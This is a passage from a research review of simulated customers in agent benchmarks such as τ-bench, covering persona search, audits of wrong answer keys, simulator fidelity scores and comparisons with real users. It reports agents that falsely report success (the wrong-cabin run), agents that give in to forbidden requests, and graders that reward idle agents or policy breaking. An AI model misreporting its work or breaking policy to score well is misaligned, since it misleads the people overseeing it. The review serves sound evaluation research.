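Both parts depend on 19 measurements of the customer's messages, such as their length, how often the customer pushes back, and how many identifying details the customer gives at the start. Human-likeness is a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that a conversation came from a real person. Coverage is high if every real customer has a similar simulated one and every simulated customer has a similar real one. Without the coverage part, the search could settle on a single type of customer that the classifier mistakes for real.

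On retail tasks, human-likeness rose from 0.11 for the standard simulator to 0.78 for the new simulated customers, compared with 0.95 for real people. Coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.60, almost the human level of 0.61. Large gains are unsurprising because the search optimised these scores. In a more independent test, annotators judged the new simulated customers to be human in 80.4% of cases, real people in 80.0%, and the standard simulator in 46.5%.

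The search turned general traits, such as "terse" and "ambiguous", into specific instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the opening message or answering one question at a time. These habits make the task harder for the agent without changing the correct outcome, as long as the customer eventually supplies the missing facts.

The researchers used the personas mainly to train agents. They trained one agent on conversations with standard simulated customers, and another on the same amount of data with the new personas mixed in. Against TraitBasis's difficult customers, the second agent did 17% better on retail tasks and 8% better on airline and retail combined. In 239 live conversations with people, the second agent succeeded 36.4% of the time and the first 29.5%. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 23% improvement. If the conversations were split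 evenly between the agents, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points.

### Training a simulator for control

A tester with enough recorded conversations can also train a model to play customers. Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães (2024), in *Multi-trait User Simulation with Adaptive Decoding for Conversational Task Assistants*, train a separate small add-on for each trait and combine the add-ons' word probabilities as the model writes. They found that training a single model on all the traits at once made extreme traits milder. For a customer with poor fluency, the single model's distance from the target was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for the specialised model.

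A trained simulator can be hard to tell from a real user. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw one real and one simulated conversation side by side and tried to pick the real one. When a general-purpose model played the user, they were right more than 98% of the time. When the trained model did, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

A simulator can sound human and still react wrongly to a new agent. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) traces this to a common way of preparing the training data. Developers collect old conversations, label each one by how it went, and train the simulator to produce the customer's messages from the label. A customer labeled "frustrated" may have been frustrated only because the old agent was bad. The simulator learns to be angry whenever it sees that label, even with an agent that does everything right.

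In one numerical example, customers buy one product 80% of the time when the agent recommends it, and another 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a sale. A simulator that first picks "sale" or "no sale" at this rate and then acts it out will buy half the time, whatever the agent recommends. A new agent that recommends only the first product should make a sale in 80% of conversations, but in the simulation it still makes a sale in only 50%.

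Correcting the results afterwards becomes impractical as conversations get longer. One could give each simulated conversation a weight to make up for the difference between the agents. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if every turn adds a mismatch with variance of at least η, the variance of these weights after T turns is at least

(1 + η)^T − 1.

With η = 0.1, this is about 1.6 after 10 turns and 5.7 after 20, so a few conversations would dominate the result.

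Their main remedies are to specify only what is true before the conversation starts, such as low patience, and to update the customer's mood at each turn based on what has happened so far. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling emotional users, similarly uses a prompted model as its simulator, which updates scores for anger and trust after every reply. A generic apology moves a score by one or two points, while a reply that deals with the complaint moves it by three to five.

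This distinction also separates the other methods, though both kinds of test are legitimate. The rule-based impatient customer loses his temper only when the agent fails or takes too long. A good agent therefore meets less anger, and the test partly measures whether an agent avoids provoking people. TraitBasis applies impatience from the first message, however well the agent does, so it measures how well the agent copes with people who are already hostile.

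### Why the drops don't form one scale

| Source of the behaviour | What protects the label | Reported effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* | A tracker makes sure that all facts come up | 1.9 to 7.0 points lost on τ-bench |
| Written personas, by Bao and colleagues | The simulator knows the true goal | 13 points between the easiest and hardest persona |
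| Steered activations, by He and colleagues | The goal stays in the instructions | 2% to 40% of the original score lost |
| Real profiles, by Zhu and colleagues | The goal stays in the instructions | 3.2 and 3.5 points lost on average |

The figures in the table use different units, so they don't show that steering is the toughest test or that real people are an easy one. On τ-bench, rambling customers lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 6.0 points and GPT-4.1-nano's by 5.2. These similar drops are 13% and 43% of the models' original scores, because GPT-4.1-nano solved only 12% of the tasks to begin with.

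The baselines also differ. Zhu and colleagues compare their customers with one who has no emotional directions, whereas τ-bench's standard customer may already be upset. An agent's score drops less when the baseline customer is already difficult. The agents and tasks vary too, and researchers choose how strong to make the simulated behavior. He and colleagues could have set α lower or higher, and no value of α corresponds to a known share of real customers.

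Impatience shows how much these choices matter. It lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.4 points in one experiment and GPT-5's retail score by nearly two thirds in another. The customer in the first experiment became angry only after a trigger and always supplied the facts, while the customer in the second was impatient throughout and could withhold them. To find out how much of the difference comes from the simulator, a tester would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with both customers and report the results in points.

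### Stress tests and caricatures

He and colleagues defend testing with difficult customers, arguing that agents which look reliable in ordinary tests can fail badly with them. The Omar Davis run supports this, since an agent that puts a passenger in the wrong cabin and reports success has a fault worth fixing, whichever customer exposed it. Rare customers can also matter disproportionately, because an agent may do the most damage when a conversation goes badly. A tester who used only typical customers might need thousands of runs to find such a fault.

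Zhu et al. object that hand-written directions produce behaviour that no real person would show, and that agents lose points for handling it badly. Their evidence is about written directions, so it doesn't directly count against steering. He et al. also have some evidence that their simulated customers are realistic, since annotators preferred them to prompted ones in 63% of direct comparisons. But these annotators, too, only compared simulations with each other. Half of the steered conversations became more extreme as they went on, and nobody has shown how often this happens with real customers.

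The two sides are partly answering different questions. A single extreme customer can prove that an agent has a fault, provided that someone reads the run and confirms that the customer kept to the task. It can't show how often the fault will occur. For that, the tester needs to know how common each kind of customer is. If an agent succeeds with 70% of ordinary customers and 40% of very hostile ones, and 5% of customers are very hostile, its overall rate is

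0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 40% = 68.5%.

The hostile customers reduce the success rate by 30 points within their own group but by only 1.5 points overall. *AgentWorld* (2026) lets testers build such a mixed population by drawing personality scores from a distribution, such as one with an average agreeableness of 0.2 out of 1. But the overall success rate is only as realistic as the average the tester chooses.

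## Wrong answer keys and simulated users who break their instructions

A synthetic test can be faulty even if its simulated users resemble real ones, because the stored answer may be wrong or the simulated user may ignore its private instructions. People who audited τ-bench and its successors found both faults often enough to change agents' scores and, in one case, their ranking.

### Labels that a correct agent cannot match

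For *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand and found errors in the gold traces. In one airline task, a passenger's flight was delayed, and the agent in the gold trace sends him a $150 certificate. The policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and the passenger wants neither, so an agent that follows the policy fails. In a retail task, the agent in the gold trace exchanges an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different one. The researchers estimate that, with such errors in the labels, an agent could score at most roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

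Suppose that 8 of 50 tasks have wrong labels and a perfect agent fails all eight. It scores 42/50, or 84%, and its pass^k is also 84% for every k, because repeating a task doesn't correct its label. An agent that breaks the rules can score higher. If it solves 38 of the 42 correctly labeled tasks, and in 5 of the mislabeled ones grants a request that the policy forbids but the label requires, it scores 43/50, or 86%.

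Agents differ in how easily they give in to customers who push for something forbidden. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in on 13 sound airline tasks of this kind, though the two had similar pass^5 scores. If a task's label wrongly requires the forbidden action, a pushier customer could even raise an agent's score.

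Other labels store only one outcome when several are correct. In one task, the passenger books a new flight and the stored booking has no checked bags. An agent that added three free bags failed, although that booking would be just as valid. Cuadron and colleagues also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones too vague. For example, some customers ask to pay with "the credit card" when they have two on file and only one matches the label.

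They corrected the labels, made the customers' instructions more specific, and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. The table shows average success over three runs.

| Agent | Airline, original → corrected | Retail, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% → 78.9% | 77.1% → 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% → 72.1% | 73.3% → 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% → 58.5% | 64.3% → 66.9% |

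On airline tasks, GPT-5 moved from last place to first. With 50 tasks, the original 6-point gap could have been chance, but the corrected 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen is less likely to be. The gains come from both better labels and clearer simulated customers, so they don't show how much the wrong labels alone had lowered scores. Some of the corrections probably had no effect on scores. For instance, one removes unnecessary flight searches from a gold trace, but a final-state check ignores searches.

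Kirgis and colleagues audited the airline tasks separately and found faults in 25 of the 50. Nine labels contradicted the policy, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a cabin upgrade tool that changed only the price. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents passed the faulty tasks in all five runs less than 2% of the time. Part of this rise came from the method, because the search for faults began with tasks that nearly every agent failed. A person then checked each task, but could still have mistaken a very hard task for a faulty one.

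The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, so whether a task is faulty is partly a matter of judgment. The airline leaderboard on Princeton's *Benchmark* page now uses only 26 of them. Sierra instead repaired the tasks for *τ³-Bench*, using the audit by Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon and corrections from others, including Anthropic. Sierra lists telecom among the repaired domains, but the paper *MAD-OPD* describes the telecom tasks as unchanged. If Sierra is right, the generated telecom tasks needed some repairs too, and their contrast with the hand-written tasks is weaker evidence for automatic checks than it seemed.

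### Tasks that an idle agent passes

A task can have a correct label and still test very little. Some customers in τ-bench ask for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The database should then stay as it was, as in the infeasible tasks of Wang and colleagues, so an agent that does nothing passes a final-state check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were of this kind. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while the GPT-4o agent scored 35%. An agent that left the database unchanged but printed all of it would pass a few more tasks, because the checking program only searches the agent's messages for the required text.

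*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the labels by running attempts, built from each gold trace, whose correct score was known. The gold trace and a version with a harmless extra lookup should pass. An idle run should fail, as should a near-miss that leaves out one step or shifts one argument to a neighbouring value. Of 146 airline and banking tasks in the *τ²-Bench* family, 89 scored every attempt correctly. Another 33 rejected the idle run but accepted at least one near-miss, catching only 53% of near-misses on average. In the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the idle run passed the database comparison, and in 23 of them it got full marks.

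Correcting a wrong label can add to this problem. Once the gold trace no longer includes sending the delayed passenger a certificate, the trace changes nothing, so an agent that does nothing passes.

These tasks also hide robustness drops. Suppose impatient customers make an agent give up on 20 of every 100 conversations that it would otherwise have handled correctly. On tasks that require a change, its score falls by 20 points. On the 23 tasks where an idle run gets full marks, giving up costs it nothing. Across all 50 airline tasks, the measured drop is

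27/50 × 20 = 10.8 points,

or about half the real one. A tester can reduce the problem by also requiring the agent to look up the reservation, or to tell the customer why the change is impossible.

Zhang and colleagues' method needs only a gold trace and a program, so a generator could apply it to every task it produces. However, it assumes the gold trace is correct. If the trace sends a forbidden certificate, the variants built from it will confirm that the check rewards sending one. Keren and colleagues' verifier has a similar limit, since it shows that a label is reachable but not that the customer asked for it.

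### What the label cannot show about the customer

The simulated user can make a score misleading even when the label is right. If the kettle customer is supposed to wait for questions but opens with her name, ZIP code, both orders and the new address, the agent can reach the correct final state and score 1 without having to find anything out. In another run, she forgets about the kettle and ends the conversation after the lamp. The kettle order keeps its old address, so the agent scores 0 for a request it never received, and the final database doesn't show that the user caused the failure.

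Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The reviewers checked whether the customer followed its instructions, used its tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally. They called an error critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task.

| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
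|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 50 | 8 (16%) | 3 (6%) |
| Retail | 50 | 20 (40%) | 6 (12%) |
| Airline | 100 | 47 (47%) | 13 (13%) |

Barres and colleagues attribute telecom's lower error rate to the mock phone, which limits what the customer can do and report. The difference in total errors between telecom and retail is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in critical errors, three conversations against six, is too small to show that the phone prevents the errors that matter most for scores.

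### Scoring the simulated user separately

*UserProxyBench*, by Jain and Sandhu, measures role adherence, meaning how well a simulated user follows its private instructions, regardless of whether the agent succeeds. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 writes four to eight criteria, each of which must quote the passage of the instructions it comes from. One passage tells the customer to wait until the agent asks for specific information. GPT-5.6 Sol reviews the criteria, and Opus then grades each conversation without knowing which model played the customer.

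If cᵢⱼ is 1 when the customer meets criterion j in conversation i and 0 when it doesn't, the result for a conversation with m criteria is

fᵢ = cᵢ₁ × cᵢ₂ × … × cᵢₘ,

and the User Fidelity Score is the average of fᵢ over all conversations. One failed criterion is enough to fail the conversation, so the score is strict. A customer that met each of six criteria 97% of the time, independently, would score only 0.97⁶, or about 83%.

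The telecom comparison described earlier, with GPT-5.5 as the agent and seven models as the customer, was part of a larger experiment with 375 tasks: 114 each from telecom and retail, 50 from airline and 97 from banking. The table gives averages over the four domains, along with the cost of the customer's side of a conversation.

| Model playing the customer | Cost | Agent's success | User Fidelity Score |
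|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6¢ | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4¢ | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 2.5¢ | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 1.8¢ | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 1.5¢ | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.6¢ | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.4¢ | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The same agent's success rate varied by 15.2 points overall and by almost 30 points in retail. The customer committed at least one violation in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

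The agent's score is a poor guide to how well the simulated customer follows its instructions. Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-5.4-mini followed their instructions at similarly low rates when playing the customer, yet the agent scored 13.5 points higher with Qwen. The kind of violation matters more than the number. When customers departed from their goal, for example by stopping early or accepting an outcome they should have refused, the agent's success rate was 51.5 points lower on average. When they gave information before the agent asked for it, by far the most common violation, the success rate was only 4.3 points lower, and in more than half of the comparisons it was higher.

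Early disclosure still changes what the test measures. In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer had volunteered facts. One telecom customer opened by giving his name and phone number, so the agent didn't have to ask for them. Real callers may well do the same, and the score doesn't measure realism. But this conversation can't show a tester whether the agent asks for missing details.

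A more expensive model doesn't necessarily follow instructions better when simulating a customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about ten times as much as Gemma 31B and broke its instructions more often. Price matters most to developers who train agents on simulated conversations. Jain and Sandhu calculate that 64 conversations for each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $1,100 with Gemma 31B as the customer and $3,600 with Gemini, which scored 1.9 points higher.

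The same language model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations for all of these fidelity figures. Human checking was light, with one author reading ten tasks in full and 50 further criteria or judgments. In telecom, Jain and Sandhu could also compare the judge's verdicts with the record of tool calls. In 54 of 658 conversations, the customer never made a change to the phone that the gold trace required. The judge passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of these, and in 20 it had applied a criterion directly relevant to the missing action. Some of these verdicts may be right, because a customer shouldn't act until the agent asks. But the judge probably missed some violations, so the true number could be higher than reported.

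### When the simulator causes the robustness drop

Suppose an agent would succeed with 80% of patient customers and 80% of impatient ones, as long as they kept to their instructions. Now suppose that the model playing them makes a critical error in 5% of the patient conversations and 15% of the impatient ones. The measured success rates are

0.95 × 80% = 76% and 0.85 × 80% = 68%.

The tester sees a robustness drop of 8 points, but the agent caused none of it. Such an error gap is plausible because a persona gives the model more instructions, which may conflict with the task. In *RealUserSim*, for instance, a hesitant profile led one simulated customer to accept a cancellation he was supposed to refuse. Even a small gap can matter, since several of the drops reported for difficult customers are only 2 to 7 points.

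If people have measured the critical error rate for each kind of customer, a tester can correct each score by dividing it by the share of conversations without such errors. Here 76/0.95 and 68/0.85 both give 80%. This works only if the errors are spread evenly over the tasks. They are probably more common in long tasks, which the agent is also more likely to fail, and in that case the corrected scores are too high.

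Early disclosure can produce the opposite mistake. If a model told to play a vague customer states every fact at once, the agent will seem robust to vague customers even though the test didn't include one.

### Keeping simulated users to their role

Giving the customer tools makes it harder to invent facts about a phone, but it doesn't control when the customer speaks. Jain and Sandhu's results show this limit. Averaged over the seven models, fidelity was 55% in telecom and between 78% and 82% in the other three domains, the reverse of what Barres and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and standards, and early disclosure probably explains much of the difference, since the strict criteria count it as a failure. Tools also suit only tasks in which the customer has something to operate. A shopper who wants to cancel an order for a lamp, for example, has no device whose state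 could constrain what she says.

*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead revives the agenda that Schatzmann and colleagues used in 2007, a stack of things the customer still has to say. A language model updates the stack before each message and writes the message in a separate step, so the kettle order stays on the stack until the customer has dealt with it.

On retail tasks, this customer did better than the standard one from *τ²-Bench* on every kind of error that Zheng and colleagues counted.

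| Error by the simulated user | Standard | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a constraint in its instructions | 44.8% | 21.7% |
| Leaves part of its goal unfinished | 18.5% | 10.6% |
| Invents facts | 16.1% | 11.5% |
| Ends the conversation too early | 8.4% | 6.4% |

Averaged across six models playing the customer, the same agent's success rate in retail rose from 46% to 58% with ARGUS, so much of the agent's apparent failure was due to the simulator. In airline, ARGUS also followed its instructions better, but the agent's average success rate fell slightly, from 42% to 40%. A more faithful customer can also make the agent's job harder, because it stops giving away facts and accepting poor compromises.

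ARGUS reduces violations, but a third of the agent's successes still involved one, compared with 48% to 61% for the five other simulators tested. The same language model judged the customers and played the agent they talked to. If the program gets the goal wrong when it builds the stack, the customer will consistently pursue the wrong goal, and the method doesn't yet check for this.

Zheng and colleagues suggest comparing agents only on conversations in which the customer met every criterion. This removes the customer's mistakes but may favor short, easy conversations, since long ones tend to offer more chances to break a rule. Discarding the flagged conversations could also hide failures that the agent caused, as could discarding runs in which the customer leaves. It is safer to rerun the flagged conversations with the same task and customer, and to report both scores.

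People are still the best check on the labels and the simulated customers, even after a program has replayed every gold trace. *τ-Emotion-Bench* used manual review as well as automatic checks on all 580 of its generated tasks, and found 101 that needed correction. Language models can shorten the work. When Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for faulty airline tasks, the models found 23 and 24, respectively, of the 25 that people had identified. They also flagged 12 and 9 tasks that the people considered sound, so a person still has to decide which flagged tasks are faulty.

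A robustness test needs less reading than a full audit, because only tasks with different outcomes for the two customers affect the measured drop. The earlier example had 69 such tasks out of 460, or 138 conversations. Pisupati and colleagues measured 20 minutes per run, so one person could read them all in 46 hours and separate the agent's mistakes from the customer's. To find drops hidden by early disclosure, the reader would also need to read a sample of the tasks that the agent passed with both customers.

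## Simulated users compared with real people

A simulated customer can follow all its instructions and still behave unlike a person. When the agent asks for the new address, the simulated customer might answer in a polite full sentence, while a real customer would type only the street and number. Jain and Sandhu's fidelity score rates both replies the same, so measuring realism requires people.

Two research teams have replaced the simulated user in τ-bench with real people while keeping the agent, the tasks and the automatic scoring the same.

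| | *Lost in Simulation* | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 340, in four countries | 451, in the United States |
| Tasks | 18 retail | 115 retail and 50 airline |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Simulated users | GPT-4o in the main comparison | 31 models |
| Agent's success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Agent's success with simulated users | 50.0% | up to 77.8% |

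### Eighteen tasks in four countries

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and gave each person four retail tasks. They removed names and hints about personality from the instructions so participants would talk in their own way.

Before involving people, Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 τ-bench retail tasks with four different models playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The range of almost 9 points is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. But Sonnet 4.5 came out long after τ-bench and may have been trained on the tasks. The researchers couldn't tell whether the higher success rate with Sonnet 4.5 came from that or from the model's greater ability.

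To compare simulated users with people, they sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty, according to how many of five simulated runs had succeeded. They then calculated

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. An error of zero would mean that simulation predicts the success rate with people perfectly at every level.

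For US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded, it succeeded with 39.0% of people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

The hardest level is the only one where the agent did clearly better with people than with simulated users. If the six levels have equal weight, the sizes of their gaps add up to 6 × 15.1 = 90.6 points. If gaps count as negative where the agent did worse with people, the sum is 6 × (45.2 − 50.0) = −28.8. Without the hardest level, these sums become 59.8 and −59.6. They are almost equal in size, so at each of the other five levels the agent did worse with people, or at best about equally well.

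### The effect of sorting by five runs

Part of the surprising result on the hardest tasks probably comes from the way the tasks were chosen. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time fails all five runs with probability

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

The hardest level therefore includes some tasks that were only fairly hard, but that the agent failed every time by chance. The agent would score above 0% on those in any new set of conversations, whether with people or with the same simulated user. Similarly, the easiest level includes some tasks on which the agent did well partly by chance, and it would do worse on those in a new set.

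Seshadri and colleagues could have removed this bias by doing new simulated runs on the 18 chosen tasks, but they seem to have reused the runs they had used to sort the tasks. They report a simulated success rate of 50.0% on these tasks, which is exactly the average of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. New runs would have matched that figure only by luck.

The size of the bias depends on how the true success rates are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7, which is 14% for no successes, 57% for three and 86% for five. Sorting could then explain about 14 of the 31 points by which people did better on the hardest tasks. The other 17 points are based on only three tasks. At the 60% level, sorting explains only 3 of the 21 points by which people did worse, so the overestimate there is much better supported.

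Under the same assumption, a simulator that matched people perfectly would still show an average calibration error of about 8.6 points, because the sorting runs are a noisy measure of its success rate. More than half of the 15.1-point error could therefore be noise.

The levels are also unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to limit its politeness and reran the 18 tasks, 11 changed level. They attribute this to sensitivity to the prompt, but chance alone would move about 11 tasks if the true success rates are spread evenly, because two sets of five runs would then give the same number of successes for only about 37% of tasks.

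This makes their attempts to improve the simulator hard to judge. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants. They sorted the tasks again after each change, so much of either result could be chance. Success rates in the new runs ranged from 46.7% to 55.6%, which supports the overall average of 50%.

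### Differences by dialect, age and country

The sorting bias can't explain differences between groups of people, because every group did the same tasks and Seshadri and colleagues compared each group with the same simulated runs. They recruited about 40 people for each row below, except the two totals and the row for the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), for which they found only 22.

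| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
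| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent's average success with speakers of Standard American English was almost exactly the simulated 50.0%. For AAVE speakers, the simulation overestimated success by more than 10 percentage points. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant after accounting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

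The gap between the dialects grows from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest. The 19-point figure is uncertain, because 22 people produced only 88 conversations and the margin of error on their success rate is about 10 points either way. The differences between countries are not statistically significant.

It is less clear whether dialect itself causes the gap. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, and participants labeled their own everyday English. The two groups wrote messages of similar length and were polite about equally often. The clearest difference was in how often the agent chose the right tool but gave it wrong details, which happened in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with Standard American English speakers. The agent may have misread what the AAVE speakers wrote, or they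 may have given it different details, and someone would have to read the conversations to find out which.

An average from simulated users can closely match the service one group of customers gets while overstating the service another group gets. A company testing an agent could not detect this from the simulated results alone.

### An index of resemblance

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* covers more tasks and many more simulators, but only US participants. People held three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, 495 in all, and afterwards filled in a survey about the agent. The researchers then ran 31 language models as the customer on the same tasks and summarized the comparison with people in one number from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index.

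Four of its six parts describe how customers behave. Each part averages several measurements, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so the score for politeness is 200 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The fifth part of the index is 100 × (1 − calibration error), with the error as a fraction. The sixth compares the simulator's survey answers with people's. The index is the plain average of all six parts.

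The table shows the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, next to the scores the researchers got by comparing one batch of human conversations with another.

| Part of the index | What it measures | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much the customer gives, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Doubt, questions, pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
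| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of approach | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | Calibration error | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Answers to the survey | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average | **76.0** | **92.7** |

The simulator scores 16.7 points below people on the index. About 11 of those points come from communication style and ratings, and less than one comes from outcomes, the part that matters most to someone who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds. Because the index weights all six parts equally, a simulator that stopped using dashes and saying "please" could score much higher without becoming a better test.

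People and GPT-4o differed widely on individual behaviors. People kept 29.0% of their messages to three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people and switched to another approach more than twice as often. In one retail task, a person and GPT-4o each tried to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed only those, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight messages to finish, and GPT-4o needed three.

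Some of the measurements are crude. The "reaction to errors" part counts emotional or accusing words in all of a customer's messages, whether or not the agent has just made an error. The researchers acknowledge that this links reactions to errors only at the level of whole conversations.

More capable models don't necessarily simulate customers more realistically. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Stronger models tended to do better only in OpenAI's family. Four models trained to imitate users or other people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

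Telling a model about these differences didn't help either. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after mistakes. On 50 tasks, its polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

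### Resemblance and outcomes can part company

A simulated user's realistic manner would be most useful if it also made the agent succeed and fail as it does with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measures this with calibration errors, but its main table and appendix report different values. GPT-4o's error is 0.206 in the main table and 0.096 in the appendix. The error between batches of people is 0.069 and 0.081, respectively. A few simulators come close to the human figure in each set, but not the same ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet equals it in the appendix, though its overall index is low at 60.3, and is far from it in the main table. DeepSeek-V3.1's error is about 0.12 in both. The errors are a poor basis for choosing a simulator until someone resolves the discrepancy.

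*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) used 483 of the same human conversations to rank several kinds of simulator by how human they seemed and by how well they reproduced the agent's successes and failures. The two rankings differed, so a tester has to check outcomes separately. The personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* did best on a classifier of human-like behaviour, but that classifier uses the same features that the search for those personas had optimised. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, which turns a recorded conversation into a list of commands for the simulator, reproduced outcomes more closely than other persona methods, though they had an interest in that result.

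An index based on averages can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) damaged a simulated user in ten ways, for example by replacing its goal, removing its requirements, or telling it to approve broken work. The behavioural index from the 165-task study didn't reliably fall for any of the ten. Their tasks differed from that study's, with users and agents building things such as web apps and games, and they were promoting their own measure, which caught all ten faults. Still, a customer who asks for the wrong thing can be just as brief and polite as one who asks for the right thing, so the index is no substitute for checking role adherence.

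### Does simulation make agents look better?

The agent in the 165-task study succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The researchers call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer the information the agent needs and tolerate its mistakes. The 77.8% figure overstates the problem because it comes from the most favourable of 31 simulators. The agent succeeded less often with the specialised models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' poor instruction-following rather than greater realism.

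The two studies agree more than their summaries suggest. Seshadri and colleagues also found a higher average success rate in simulation, by about 5 points for US participants. The exception in their study is the level where every simulated run had failed. The simulated success rate there is zero, so it can't overestimate the real one. The larger study's rates of 63.6% and 77.8% are averages over all its tasks, so such an exception wouldn't show in them.

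Both studies also found simulated customers too polite. Seshadri and colleagues found polite words in 39.2% of the simulated customer's messages and 19.9% of people's. The simulated customer also asked questions about twice as often. The larger study describes simulators as wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers and people sent similar numbers of messages, with similar numbers of words in each. The results differ possibly because Seshadri and colleagues had removed the directions about personality, while participants in the larger study were asked to play the character in the instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that models tend to exaggerate such directions. In one retail task, the customer played by GPT-4o wondered whether they were cursed with bad luck, while the person playing the same customer sounded only a little hesitant.

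The amount by which simulation inflates success varies with the simulating model, the customers and the tasks, so neither study justifies subtracting 5 or 14 points from a new benchmark result.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

The larger study also asked people whether the agent had completed their task. They said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures. They said it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those scored as successes. People were therefore about as likely to report getting what they wanted in conversations scored as failures as in those scored as successes. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were also nearly the same for both groups.

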